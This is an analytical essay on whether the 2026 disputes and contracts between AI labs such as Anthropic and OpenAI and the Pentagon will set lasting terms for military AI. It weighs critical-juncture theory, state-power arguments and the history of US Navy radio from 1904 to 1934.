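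Their model is Henry Ashby Turner's history of January 1933, the month before Hitler became chancellor of Germany. Turner identified about a dozen men whose decisions mattered. He concluded that a return to full democracy was no longer possible but a military regime was. The army could control the streets, many officers disliked Hitler, and his party was losing votes. This counterfactual is persuasive because it requires far fewer changes to the record than a claim that Germany could have become a stable democracy that month.

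García-Montoya and Mahoney add a stricter standard, under which a critical event must have been both unexpected and important to the outcome. They judge importance by how much history would have to change for the outcome to occur without the event, or for the event to occur without the outcome. A surprising quarrel may fail the standard because it had no consequences. A decisive step may fail because it was so predictable that the explanation lies in what made it predictable.

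Studying only survivors also misleads because historians who trace an existing institution back to its origin will always find a founding moment, and will never see the founding moments that led nowhere. Capoccia avoided this problem in his research on European democracies between the world wars by comparing crises that destroyed democratic government with crises that it survived. He could then see which decisions made the difference, which he could not have learned from the collapses alone.

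Comparing cases also has a weakness, because a government that knows how an earlier bargain turned out may bargain differently, and the later case is then not an independent test of the theory. This affects any comparison of AI with radio, the telephone and the internet, since many of the people now writing the rules know those histories. The early bargains over those technologies also get attention because the networks became important. The settlements that governments and companies abandoned in those cases therefore deserve as much weight as the ones that lasted.

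## The case that today's terms will harden

Before any lab had put a model on the Pentagon's classified networks, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) studied the history of older international bodies and warned that early choices about AI governance "may have long-lasting impacts" on what later policymakers can do. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, they argued that a badly designed global body could be worse than a patchwork of small ones, because it might block better efforts without achieving anything itself. They also thought moving slowly was risky, since some actors could set "de facto arrangements" while governments negotiated. They were writing about treaties, but a company and a defense ministry can also create such arrangements by signing terms that no legislature has considered.

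Charlotte Stix's *Foundations for the Future* (2021) called institution building "one of the critical path dependencies we are developing now". Stix reasoned that experts cannot agree on how AI will develop, so nobody knows what rules it will need. Institutions are hard to change once created, and in an emergency officials use existing ones because that is quicker than building new ones. Governments therefore end up applying early institutions to problems their designers did not foresee. Stix thought that deciding not to create an institution could also have lasting effects.

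She was writing about public agencies, and her main example was a possible European AI Agency. An agency has a legal mandate, a budget and employees who want it to continue, while a two-year prototype contract has little to sustain it. Her point about emergencies still applies to contracts, because an official in a hurry will probably reuse last year's clause. Her point about institutions that governments choose not to build also applies, because contracts have filled the gap Congress left.

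Later writers make the claim more generally. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) calls for evaluating AI infrastructure before the dependencies around it become hard to reverse. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), on AI policy in Africa, adds that countries with no part in the early bargains may have to live under rules written elsewhere. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that have lasting effects on how later models behave. For example, restrictions that developers train into one model may pass to its successors.

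These works rely heavily on the general theory and on examples from other technologies. Jedlička's clearest example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Britain settled a dispute over gauge with an act of Parliament in 1846, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty in the United States. Railways benefit greatly from sharing a gauge, but it is much less clear that armies and labs benefit from using the same contract terms.

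The break between the Pentagon and Anthropic is a specific example of this worry. Contracting specialists said the supply-chain-risk designation could set "a dangerous precedent" for innovative companies (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment*, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy program at Oxford, described the designation as "an attempt to rewrite the terms" on which frontier AI companies do business with the government (*The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, 2026).

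Together these writers supply four premises: the law does not settle what military AI may do, a few people are settling it quickly, they could have settled it differently, and each decision makes the next one harder to reverse. If all four are true, the present is a critical juncture.

### Unsettled law and hurried deals

Rosen's main evidence for the legal gap is that DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, is internal Pentagon policy, not a statute. She adds that armies already use AI to generate targets in systems that are not fully autonomous, and that neither law nor policy has adequately addressed the resulting harm to civilians. An essay in Lawfare makes a similar point about Congress, which has imposed some reporting requirements but no substantive rules on which AI applications the military may pursue.

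A lawyer could object that plenty of law already applies. Tillipman herself notes that the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act limit the government regardless of a contract's terms. Purchasing rules also apply. In *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026), she explains that the government buys AI through several legal routes that divide rights and leverage differently. The most common route treats a model as ordinary commercial software.

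That objection limits the premise but does not refute it. Purchasing rules determine what rights each side has in a sale, but not whether a model may choose targets. Surveillance law is older than the AI analysis of purchased records that worries Amodei. Congress may still act. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, October 2026) describes a bill that would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Neither would prohibit any use.

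The premise that a few people are deciding quickly is easier to support. The July 2025 awards went to four companies, and OpenAI negotiated its classified agreement in a few days. Rosen points out that the parties worked out OpenAI's safeguards in private, without congressional oversight. Jedlička argues that when power is this concentrated and regulation this light, individual leaders' peculiarities can affect the result.

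But small groups negotiate defense contracts in private all the time, and most of those contracts have little lasting effect. Chatham House, in *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), considers whether the feud was "a simple contractual dispute". Sellers often restrict how customers use a technology, and a buyer who dislikes the restrictions can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. Chatham House replies that Hegseth went much further. He threatened to cut Anthropic off from every company that supplies the military, which no ordinary customer could do. Anthropic depends on such companies for cloud storage and chips, so carrying out the threat in full would have been "a death sentence".

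Speed is a more serious problem for the argument. People who can agree on terms in a few days can revise them just as quickly, and OpenAI and the Pentagon revised theirs within three days. The haste shows that individual choices mattered in early 2026, but it gives no reason to expect those choices to last.

### Whether early 2026 could have gone differently

The blogger TheZvi notes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the Pentagon had already accepted an original contract with Anthropic that had no "all lawful use" clause, and that such explicit wording is unusual in defense contracts. Rosen lists other ways the Pentagon could have handled the disagreement, including ending the contract or reopening the work to competition. Amodei and Michael were still exchanging draft clauses in March, which shows that both sides took a compromise seriously.

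Noahpinion argues in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that the 2026 dispute illustrates a "fundamental and inevitable conflict" between the nation-state and the corporation, because a state must hold a monopoly on the use of force. If so, any government would eventually have rejected a vendor's limits on weapons, and the people involved affected little more than when it happened.

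Even if a conflict is inevitable, it can be settled in more than one way. The same government used Claude under Anthropic's limits for about a year, then accepted an OpenAI deployment in which the company runs filters that can block requests. Noahpinion's argument explains why states resist a vendor's veto, but not why this government tolerated OpenAI's filters while designating Anthropic a security risk.

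The Lawfare essay makes a better objection, that if Anthropic held firm, "the government will simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". xAI had agreed to put Grok on classified systems before the break, so the Pentagon would probably have had at least one supplier on its preferred terms whatever happened in early 2026. The open questions were narrower ones about how much control other labs would keep, what exceptions they would get, and whether the government would punish a refusal.

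### How each decision could raise the cost of the next

The fourth premise holds only if some process makes a decision harder to reverse over time. Commentators on the dispute have suggested four such processes, involving contract templates, military dependence on AI, competition between labs and fear of punishment.

Hegseth's January memo ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Once such a clause is in the template, it stays unless an official argues for removing it, and each company that signs makes it look more normal to the next. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the purchasing for civilian agencies, has drafted its own version. According to Tillipman, the draft would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a contractor's "discretionary policies". *The End of the Foundation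 Model Era* (2026) describes rules under development that would make vendors grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. The effect might reach beyond government, since the Defense Department is the largest federal buyer of technology and its requirements "can become de facto rules", as Axios put it in *AI policy's new power center* (2026).

One secretary created the standard clause with a memo, and another could withdraw it the same way. Supporters can reply that few secretaries will want less freedom than their predecessors had, but then that preference would explain why the clause lasts, and the copying would explain very little. A better reply is that the people who write contracts may be unable to replace the clause. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the January strategy, warns that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the government's purchasing staff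 just as the memo demands more judgment from them. An office without the time or expertise to draft alternatives is likely to keep using the template, even under a secretary who would accept something else.

Dependence on AI could build up in a similar way. The prototypes that the labs agreed to build in July 2025 became the basis of tools now on classified networks, according to The Intercept. Staff then reorganize their work around those tools. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who said subordinates could not bring in work unless they had run it through AI at least once, partly "to force that learning". Every new skill and program makes losing the model more disruptive, so the military has more reason to insist on terms that stop vendors from taking it away.

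The same article contains the best evidence against this process. In September, Michael said that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved from Claude to other models, and that the work in Maven had moved months earlier. He called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic. Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) a wider choice of models on unclassified systems from 31 August. Michael had an interest in making the move sound easy, but it now looks unlikely that the military would become stuck with one lab's model.

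The military may still be stuck using AI of some kind. *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) argues that loose rules on the use of AI weaken people's judgment, and that this damage is "hard to see and harder to reverse". CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance* describes how this could happen: as systems become more reliable, people move from making judgments to overseeing the system, then to handling only exceptions. A staff that has lost the habit of checking targets itself would find a later rule requiring human judgment hard to follow, whichever company supplied the model. This argument still applies after the switch away from Claude, but it is about military practice and has little to do with the wording of any one contract.

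Competition between labs could also spread the terms. Once one capable lab accepts "any lawful use", the Pentagon can refuse other labs' exceptions without giving up much. Those labs must match the terms or lose the business, and soon no contract contains an exception that a newcomer could cite as a precedent. Altman described this pressure to his staff when he predicted that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

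Labs also compete for employees and ordinary customers, who may want the opposite. Their protests led OpenAI to seek tighter wording on surveillance, but the general rule of "all lawful purposes" stayed in place. Jedlička expects such resistance to alter the course of AI, and cites precedents from the Luddites to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI. A lab with a much better model than its rivals might win more concessions, since the Pentagon would have to settle for a worse one if it went elsewhere.

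Companies may also stop asking for limits because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, reported that the Treasury, State, and Health and Human Services departments had confirmed they were complying with the President's order. The GSA removed Anthropic from its AI platform and from a major purchasing program. Contractors were urgently trying to find out whether they could still use Claude. In September, a federal appeals court let the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stand (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). An expert interviewed by Northeastern Global News (2026) predicted that companies "may hesitate to develop safety or ethical guardrails" if doing so could shut them out of government markets.

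The penalty would also weaken the terms that other labs have already signed. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, argues that OpenAI can hold the government to its contract only by walking away. Anthropic assumed it could leave too, and offered to help with a smooth handover to another provider. If leaving brings a designation, a lab may put up with a breach instead. Cihon and colleagues describe a similar effect in trade, where negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with World Trade Organization rules.

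Other labs could also conclude from Anthropic's experience that a company can survive refusing. The California court ruled for Anthropic, Claude gained users during the dispute, and federal agencies were deploying Mythos within two months of the ban. But Anthropic had one of the best models in the world and a large commercial business, and a startup with neither would have more to fear. The chilling effect is also hard to measure, because when a company decides not to ask for a limit, there is no rejected draft to show it.

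### Freedom of use, technical safeguards or contracts themselves

People who expect the present terms to last disagree about which part of them will.

The government's freedom of use could become permanent through standard clauses and irrevocable rights. If every supplier signs an agreement like OpenAI's, which Biddle reads as allowing any use the government considers legal, a future lab that wants a firm prohibition will be asking for something no competitor has.

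Others worry that vendors' limits will become entrenched because companies build them into the models. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, objects to private corporations making decisions about warfare that should be left to states. An opinion article on Fox News, taking the Pentagon's side, argues that no company should hold "an effective veto" over national defense. To avoid this, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a design for systems whose models the government can replace. An essay in Fortune (2026) suggests government-led models or open-weight ones, which the military could run and modify itself. These remedies are available now, so vendors' limits seem less likely to last than the government's freedom to avoid them.

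Over a much longer period, the rules built into a military's AI could matter more than any contract. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a scenario in which a dominant power trains an advanced AI to enforce a constitution, gives it control over military and police systems, and stores copies of the original to check later versions against. Rules have usually changed because leaders die, successors disagree and subjects rebel, and such a system could remove all three causes. The scenario assumes AI far more capable and reliable than the models in these contracts, and the essay presents it as uncertain. The possibility is still a reason to care who writes the instructions for military AI, even if the first versions are temporary.

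The remaining possibility is that governments and companies keep using contracts to decide what military AI may do. Chatham House expects AI's future to be settled "in the fine print" until a crisis forces a change, and contrasts this with nuclear technology and aviation, which have binding international treaties. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* supports part of this approach, arguing that states should use purchasing to turn legal and policy goals into technical requirements before a weapon exists. Tillipman thinks contracts are a poor substitute for public law, and that reliance on them could reinforce itself. The administration is removing standard purchasing rules while leaving more questions to individual deals, so each deal has to settle more than the last.

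The government's freedom and the vendors' safeguards cannot both become fully entrenched, because a filter that blocks a lawful request limits that freedom. The practice of setting rules by contract could last under either, so it is the most plausible candidate for a lasting rule. It is also the hardest to test, because every renegotiation is consistent with it. Only a law that itself decided which uses are permitted would clearly count against it.

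## The case that today's terms will not decide the outcome

Two arguments count against the idea that today's terms will decide the outcome. The first is that contract terms are too weak to last. The second is that something will last, most likely the state's control over military AI, but that the first deals will not have caused it. If the clauses of 2026 have disappeared by 2030, the first argument was right. The second could be right even if every clause survives unchanged, because the state might have ended up with the same arrangement whoever signed first.

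### Why the terms may be too weak to last

Tillipman makes the fullest case that these agreements are weak. She calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate", mainly because a contract lacks what makes a statute last. Legislators debate a statute in public, it applies to everyone, and it stays in force until they repeal it. A contract binds only its parties. OpenAI's clause on domestic surveillance limits what the Pentagon may do with OpenAI's models, but not with Grok or Gemini. Eight companies now have agreements for classified networks. Unless they all negotiated the same limits, an office that finds one company's terms inconvenient can switch to another company's model without breaking any contract.

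The parties also have unequal power to change or end a deal. Federal contracts normally let the government order changes to the work and terminate "for convenience", that is, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. Under agreements known as "other transactions", these powers depend on what the parties wrote, and most of that text is secret. A lab that objects to how the military uses its model can withdraw the model altogether, if the contract and the government allow it, but by then the use it objected to has already happened.

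A term's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same, so that the rule gradually loses its effect without anyone repealing it. OpenAI's published limits refer to existing surveillance law and Pentagon policy. As Tillipman points out, any agreement between the company and the government about what that law and policy require lasts only until the government changes its interpretation. A lab that disagreed could open a dispute, but the decision might come months or years after the contested use.

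The parties can also easily amend the agreements themselves. Altman announced OpenAI's March additions by posting an internal memo on X, and the parties could drop those additions just as informally once the angry users who prompted them lose interest.

Models change faster than the contracts. Within the first year of its two-year agreement, Anthropic announced Mythos and then released a successor. It had kept Mythos from general release because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. People who write a clause for one generation of models cannot foresee everything the next will make possible. The parties would have to either renegotiate several times during each contract or choose wording general enough to cover any model, which would last longer but restrict less.

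Observers may also be overrating the break of February 2026 because it was so dramatic. Collier and Munck warn scholars not to confuse a shock with a critical juncture, which by their definition must leave lasting new institutions. In Sidney Tarrow's analysis, for example, the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock, and the juncture was the change in the American legal system that followed. Some large shocks lead to no juncture. Collier and Collier argued that even the Great Depression did not directly contribute to the political dynamics they studied. By this standard, a presidential ban and a lawsuit do not make the dispute a critical juncture unless it also produces a new institution, such as a statute or a standard clause that officials go on using.

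*AI Just Entered Its Manhattan Project Era*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge written within days of the break, was similarly doubtful. It compared the feud with Altman's firing in 2023 and the sudden fame of the Chinese lab DeepSeek in 2025, both of which had seemed enormous at the time. The contract Anthropic stood to lose was also small, worth up to $200 million when the company's revenue was running at $14 billion a year.

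Some of the essay's forecasts failed quickly. The author expected Anthropic to defeat the designation in court without much trouble, and not to work with the Pentagon again until a Democrat was president. But the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos by April, and in September an appeals court upheld one of the two designations. These errors also support the essay's main point, because if relations between a lab and the military can change that much in a few weeks, their state in any given month is a poor guide to the next twenty years.

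### Why weak terms can last anyway

The weaknesses that Tillipman lists mostly affect limits on the government. The government interprets those limits, can give work to another supplier to avoid them, and may be able to end them. It has no reason to do any of this with a clause that allows any lawful use. Even if that clause expired, little would change, because the law would still be the only limit on the military. The argument from these weaknesses is therefore convincing for the two exceptions Anthropic wanted and the surveillance clauses OpenAI obtained, but much less so for the general rule allowing any lawful use, which remains when the exceptions lapse.

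An arrangement can also continue for a while after its legal basis ends, because people depend on it. The military was reportedly still using Claude in operations in Iran when the Pentagon announced the designation on 27 February. But by September, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other models.

If nobody writes a better contract, a two-year agreement could be renewed nine times and last twenty years, even though nobody chose rules for more than two years at a time. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer the questions that contracts now settle, but until they do, contracting officers still need terms to sign. Inertia alone probably won't keep the same terms in place for twenty years, because even a small chance of change at each renewal adds up over nine of them. Terms that last that long probably suit the party with the most power to change them, which here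 is the government.

### Conditions that existed before the deals

The argument about causes starts from the government's interests. Slater and Simmons use the term "critical antecedents" for differences between countries that existed before a shared shock and partly explain why the countries diverged. They proposed the idea to balance the view that contingency defines a critical juncture. According to Collier and Munck, Slater and Simmons argue that antecedents affect both the options people face during the juncture and the long-term results.

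In Collier and Collier's study of Latin America, the ways governments dealt with unions matched, to a substantial degree, differences that existed before those governments tried to bring organized labor into politics. In some countries, landowners had been losing control over rural work and peasants were mobilizing, while in others the landowners' control remained firm. Collier and Collier did not claim that these differences determined how governments later treated unions, but someone who looked only at the negotiations with unions would have missed much of the explanation. Capoccia and Kelemen observe that large-scale historical studies often attribute the divergence during a critical juncture to earlier conditions.

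In the AI case, the existing condition most likely to shape the outcome is that every government wants the last word on the use of force. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Fried argues that the Pentagon cared less about the substance of Anthropic's limits than about the precedent they would set. Terms such as "weapon" and "human in the loop" are vague, and she thinks democracies normally leave such judgments to legislatures, courts and military authorities. If each supplier set its own restrictions, an operation might comply with one company's policy and violate another's. And once armies depend on a model, a company that can suspend access has leverage over the state.

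These reasons would apply equally to another secretary dealing with another lab, because none of them depends on Hegseth, Amodei or the wording of any contract.

Comparing countries tests this better than studying the American dispute alone. Fried describes American officials and companies arguing over which of them sets the rules, while Europeans, who depend on American models, worry about losing access to them. She also quotes the Center for a New American Security's analysis that the Chinese Communist Party recognizes no firm boundary between the state, the military and private companies. In each case, the dispute seems to follow from conditions that existed before the armed forces signed anything. But this is a rough comparison of three political systems, and it doesn't show how any of the disputes will end.

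Capoccia gives three reasons why antecedents may fail to settle an outcome. Politicians may not mobilize the groups that want a change, a change may narrowly fail, or bargaining may produce a result that none of the parties wanted. The current situation looks like the third. Neither side wanted the Pentagon to spend months replacing Claude while another part of the Defense Department adopted Anthropic's next model, and nobody could have deduced it from their aims. Still, the argument from antecedents can hold without explaining every step if the state ends up in control anyway.

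### What happened with three earlier technologies

Jade Leung tested a version of this argument in her 2019 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* She studied what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have many uses, great economic value and substantial effects on national security. She proposed that the politics of these technologies follow a predictable course and compared this idea with the American histories of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography.

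In the first phase, researchers make the basic discoveries, often with government money. Companies then commercialize them and take over most of the funding, so the state becomes a customer that depends on private suppliers. AI had reached this point when Leung was writing. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, together spent about $30 billion on research of all kinds in 2017, while the government budgeted $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems in 2019.

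The arrangement lasts until something frightens the government, such as a foreign rival or the risk of misuse. The state then uses its power to make law, which neither companies nor researchers have, to try to keep the technology from adversaries and get better access for itself.

| Technology | What alarmed the government | What the government did | How far it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | China's rise as a space power | Tightened export controls on satellites | Largely, because most firms relied on its contracts |
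| Biotechnology | The anthrax attacks of 2001 and research that could help make weapons | Restricted exports and foreign researchers, and set conditions on funding | Partly, through a mixture of law and softer oversight |
| Cryptography | Foreign espionage, cyberattacks and the loss of intelligence to encryption | Controlled exports, pressed researchers not to publish and promoted weaker standards | Poorly, because firms won looser export rules and limits on forced decryption |

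Leung predicted from these histories that governments would use export controls to restrict the spread of AI, that AI firms would split over working with the military, and that researchers would lose influence over their employers. At the time, the popular view was that the big technology companies were too powerful to regulate and that their staff could stop military work.

In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to pursue AI weapons. Leung thought the employees' success might be an anomaly, since protests at Amazon and Microsoft had failed and a defense startup called Anduril had begun work on Maven.

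Leung's predictions have held up well. The 2026 letter supporting Anthropic's limits had more than 600 signatures from Google and 90 from OpenAI, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. It helped win the surveillance clauses, but both companies kept selling to the military. Leung also correctly predicted a split, but she expected the willing sellers to be mostly traditional contractors with little public profile. Instead, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all well known, signed on the government's general terms.

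This is good evidence that the first contracts are not needed to explain who has the upper hand, since Leung knew nothing about them. The evidence is weakened by the fact that some of her predictions were easy to satisfy, because any market with several firms is likely to contain some that sell to the military and some that refuse. She also based her predictions on three cases from a single country.

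### The export controls of June 2026

Leung's prediction about export controls was the hardest to satisfy, and it came true in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with restricted cyber abilities. Fried reports that on 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees who were not American citizens. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

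The government did not publicly explain its technical reasons. Anthropic said that the problem was limited, resembled weaknesses already known in other companies' models, and did not justify withdrawing a product used by millions of people. Within weeks, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to give the government access to future frontier models before releasing them publicly.

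Fried says Executive Order 14409 of 2 June already required American AI companies to provide such access. If so, the reported agreement may mostly have settled how Anthropic would comply. A few days after the June directive, the administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and at first only approved partners could use the model while federal agencies tested it.

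This episode is the best single piece of evidence for the state-power argument. One directive took Anthropic's best models off the market overnight, regardless of what the company had won or lost in its contract negotiations. Anthropic had no Pentagon contract for the government to threaten, and it earned most of its money elsewhere. That made it look more like a cryptography firm than an aerospace firm in Leung's comparison, so the government should have had little hold over it.

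Fried sees the same tendency in all these events and expects frontier AI to become scarce infrastructure controlled, or at least influenced, by a few governments. In March, The Algorithmic Bridge similarly expected the feud to become a historical footnote but the government's move to control AI to be permanent. It left open whether Washington would nationalize a lab. Neither writer thinks the terms Anthropic refused, or those OpenAI accepted, will affect the outcome much.

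### Where states did not get the control they sought

Cryptography does not fit this argument well. Few technologies mattered more to American intelligence, and the government tried hard to keep control of it. According to Leung, the National Security Agency asked researchers to submit papers for review before publication, pressed some of them to retract their work, and had restrictions placed on research grants. The government also used a secrecy law to seize patents, controlled exports, and promoted the Clipper scheme, which would have let officials unlock encrypted messages. By the 1980s the agency had largely given up on stopping research and turned to commercial products. The companies that made them won looser export rules in the 1990s and later resisted demands for compulsory access to decrypted data.

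The government lost the argument over the general rule but still got much of what it wanted. Companies such as Apple and Google refused in public, while less visible service providers and infrastructure operators quietly gave it user data. This fits Leung's view that the state can usually find a willing supplier, but the government got far less control than it had sought.

Leung expected export controls on AI software to have limited effects for the same reason they had failed with cryptography. The events of June 2026 show that this depends on how people get the software. Customers reached Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through Anthropic, so the company could switch them off in one evening. But nobody can recall a model once its developer has let anyone download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Washington can therefore control its own companies much more easily than it can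 control the technology. Fried reports that at least seven Chinese developers offer capable systems, many with downloadable weights, and that one, GLM-5.2, approaches the leading American models on several tests of coding and agentic work.

Biotechnology raises a different problem for the argument, because an early agreement there did affect what states wanted. Leung notes that the Biological Weapons Convention established a norm against developing such weapons, which discouraged states from seeking military leadership in the field for decades. The Soviet Union secretly violated the treaty, but the United States kept out of offensive work, and its defense agencies began investing seriously in biotechnology only recently. A treaty between governments has far more authority than a contract with a startup, but the convention shows that an early rule can matter even for a technology with obvious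 military uses.

Leung says that AI could be an exception to her model. One company might become so rich that it escapes the usual pressures, or researchers might organize across borders and gain influence instead of losing it. Rivalry with China could also give the state more control than the model predicts. She also asks whether people could change the pattern by intervening at particular moments, although her theory otherwise leaves little room for choice.

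The larger gap in the argument is that state control does not determine what the state will do. A government with complete authority over military AI could require human approval for every strike or for none, and could ban the analysis of purchased data on its citizens or make it routine. The June directive concerned who could use two models, not how the armed forces may use them. State power may well explain why companies won't make the final decisions, but early terms could still influence which rules officials come to see as normal.

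### The three points on which the positions part

These positions differ on whether the labs and the military had real alternatives. People who expect the terms to harden must believe they did, since an early choice cannot have bound anyone if it was the only one possible. People who expect state power to prevail think the alternatives were narrow and concerned details such as who runs the filters. Those who stress the weakness of contracts can accept that there were many alternatives, because they think the parties can still choose among them next year. Draft clauses, offers to other labs and the choices of other governments are the best evidence of what alternatives existed.

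These views also differ on whether leaving an agreement gets harder over time. If early terms harden into lasting rules, an agreement should be harder to abandon in its tenth year than in its first. If the terms are weak, the difficulty should stay about the same, because each renewal is a new chance to change them. Someone who thinks state power decides the outcome could accept that leaving gets harder and reply that the government can make the supplier bear the burden. The Pentagon needed about half a year to move most of its classified work off Claude. If a similar change takes three years in 2030, the hardening view will look much stronger, provided that the terms of use have become harder to change along with the software.

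Finally, they disagree about whether private terms will survive court rulings, elections and new laws. The courts have so far given no clear answer in Anthropic's two cases, although the appeals court that refused in April to suspend one designation gave weight to the government's interest in "how, and through whom" it obtains AI during a war. Congress could replace the contracts with a law that contradicts or copies them. The next president takes office in January 2029. If a new administration with different views keeps "any lawful use", it may do so because every government wants that freedom or because changing the contracts has become too much trouble. Only the second reason would suggest that the early agreements decided the outcome.

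## Radio and the US Navy, 1904 to 1934

We can more easily judge whether people had real alternatives when the outcome is known and the archives are open. Early American radio meets both conditions, and the Navy was deeply involved in it. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, calls the Navy the largest single American user of radio in those years. Linwood Howeth was a retired Navy captain, which colors his judgments. The Navy asked for control of radio, held almost all American stations for nearly three years, and then lost them. Yet the federal government still has its own share of radio frequencies under a rule that dates from 1912.

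### Civilian licenses and naval stations

In June 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt asked four officers and the chief of the Weather Bureau how the government should use wireless telegraphy, which sent Morse code by radio. The Navy had set up 20 shore stations, had ten more on the way and planned about 50 beyond that. The Army, the Weather Bureau and private companies wanted many of the same sites. Stations near New York and Boston were already interfering with the Navy's signals.

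The Inter-Departmental Board on Wireless Telegraphy (1905) reported six days after its first meeting. It recommended that the Navy run a complete chain of coastal stations, take over the Weather Bureau's stations, and carry ships' messages free wherever no commercial station competed. Private stations would need a license and could not be built where they would hinder the Navy. Although most of its members were officers, the board wanted the Department of Commerce and Labor to issue the licenses, because it thought civilian supervision essential to keep "monopolies or trusts" from controlling radio.

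Roosevelt told the departments to carry out the plan, but only Congress could bind private companies, and it took eight years to do so. The companies opposed regulation of any kind. In 1910 the National Electric Signaling Company told a House subcommittee, "All that we ask is to be let alone." Representative Roberts of Massachusetts had proposed a compromise in which three officials, three company representatives and one independent scientist would write the rules within 30 days. His committee approved the idea, but Congress passed only a narrower law that year, requiring radios on passenger ships.

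According to Howeth, two things ended the deadlock. The elections of 1910 weakened the hold of big business on Congress. Then, in late 1911, other countries withdrew America's invitation to the next international radio conference, because the Senate had never ratified the convention signed in Berlin in 1906. A Senate subcommittee had finished its work on the bill before the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, although the sinking often gets the credit for the law that followed.

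The Radio Act of August 1912 (U.S. Congress, 1912) adopted the civilian half of the 1904 plan. Private stations, but not government ones, needed a license from the secretary of commerce and labor. Private stations had to keep off wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 meters. Where they interfered with a naval or military station, they had to stay silent for the first 15 minutes of each hour. Every license let the president close or take over the station "in time of war or public peril or disaster", with compensation for the owner. Private stations could still operate on the coast, and the Navy had to open its own stations to commercial messages where no company offered a regular service.

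The Act's opening section closely follows a 1905 draft bill, reprinted in Howeth, and even keeps the phrase "as a means of commercial intercourse among the several states". Officials already had this wording when Congress finally wanted a law.

### Nearly three years of naval control

Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the Navy, wanted much more control over radio than the 1912 Act gave him. In December 1916 he urged Congress to buy every commercial station within two years and to license no new ones. He complained of interference, duplicated work and poor discipline on the air, and he argued that the government must take over the stations before any war began. The American Marconi Company, a subsidiary of British Marconi, led the opposition. Most amateur associations also opposed the plan, although the American Radio Relay League backed the Navy.

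Congress had not acted when the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. The Navy then took control of all radio stations, as the government later did with the telephone system. Daniels also used the war to make purchases that the House committee had declined to allow. The Navy bought the coastal stations of American Marconi and the Federal Telegraph Company, and the Shipping Board bought the radio sets on American merchant ships. By the armistice, the government owned nearly all the coastal stations.

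The Navy had an unusually large early lead in radio, and Howeth writes that Daniels believed possession was nine-tenths of the law. But Marconi would be free to build new stations once the government's wartime powers ended, so Daniels needed a statute to keep the Navy in control. At hearings on the bill in December 1918, Representative George Edmonds accused him of taking over the commercial systems "without the consent of Congress". The committee unanimously set the bill aside on 16 January 1919, and Congress never took it up again.

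The committee that unanimously rejected the bill was led by Joshua Alexander, the Democrat who had introduced it, so the bill doesn't seem to have come close to passing. Howeth attributes the defeat partly to the elections of November 1918, in which the Republicans won both houses, but the new Congress had not yet taken office when the committee voted. The government had prepared for permanent naval control in detail and could have put it into effect the next day, but it had very little political support.

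A government monopoly also had little support inside the Navy. Daniels recalled Rear Admiral William Bullard in 1919 to direct naval communications, but Bullard told him that he opposed a monopoly and would take another post if he had to defend one. After the committee's vote, most naval officials turned to helping create a strong American company.

Private owners got their stations back on 1 March 1920. The government still owned most coastal stations, so Congress allowed naval stations to carry commercial messages for two years in places that lacked a private service. It extended this permission in 1922 and again in 1925, and made it permanent in 1927.

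### The company the Navy wanted

The Navy mainly feared that Britain, which already dominated undersea cables, would dominate radio too. General Electric had developed the Alexanderson alternator, the best transmitter available for sending signals across the Atlantic. After World War I, British Marconi offered about $3 million for 24 complete transmitters, plus $1 million toward development costs, and wanted exclusive use. Stanford Hooper, a naval officer who worked on radio, warned Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels, and the Navy Department asked General Electric to delay the sale.

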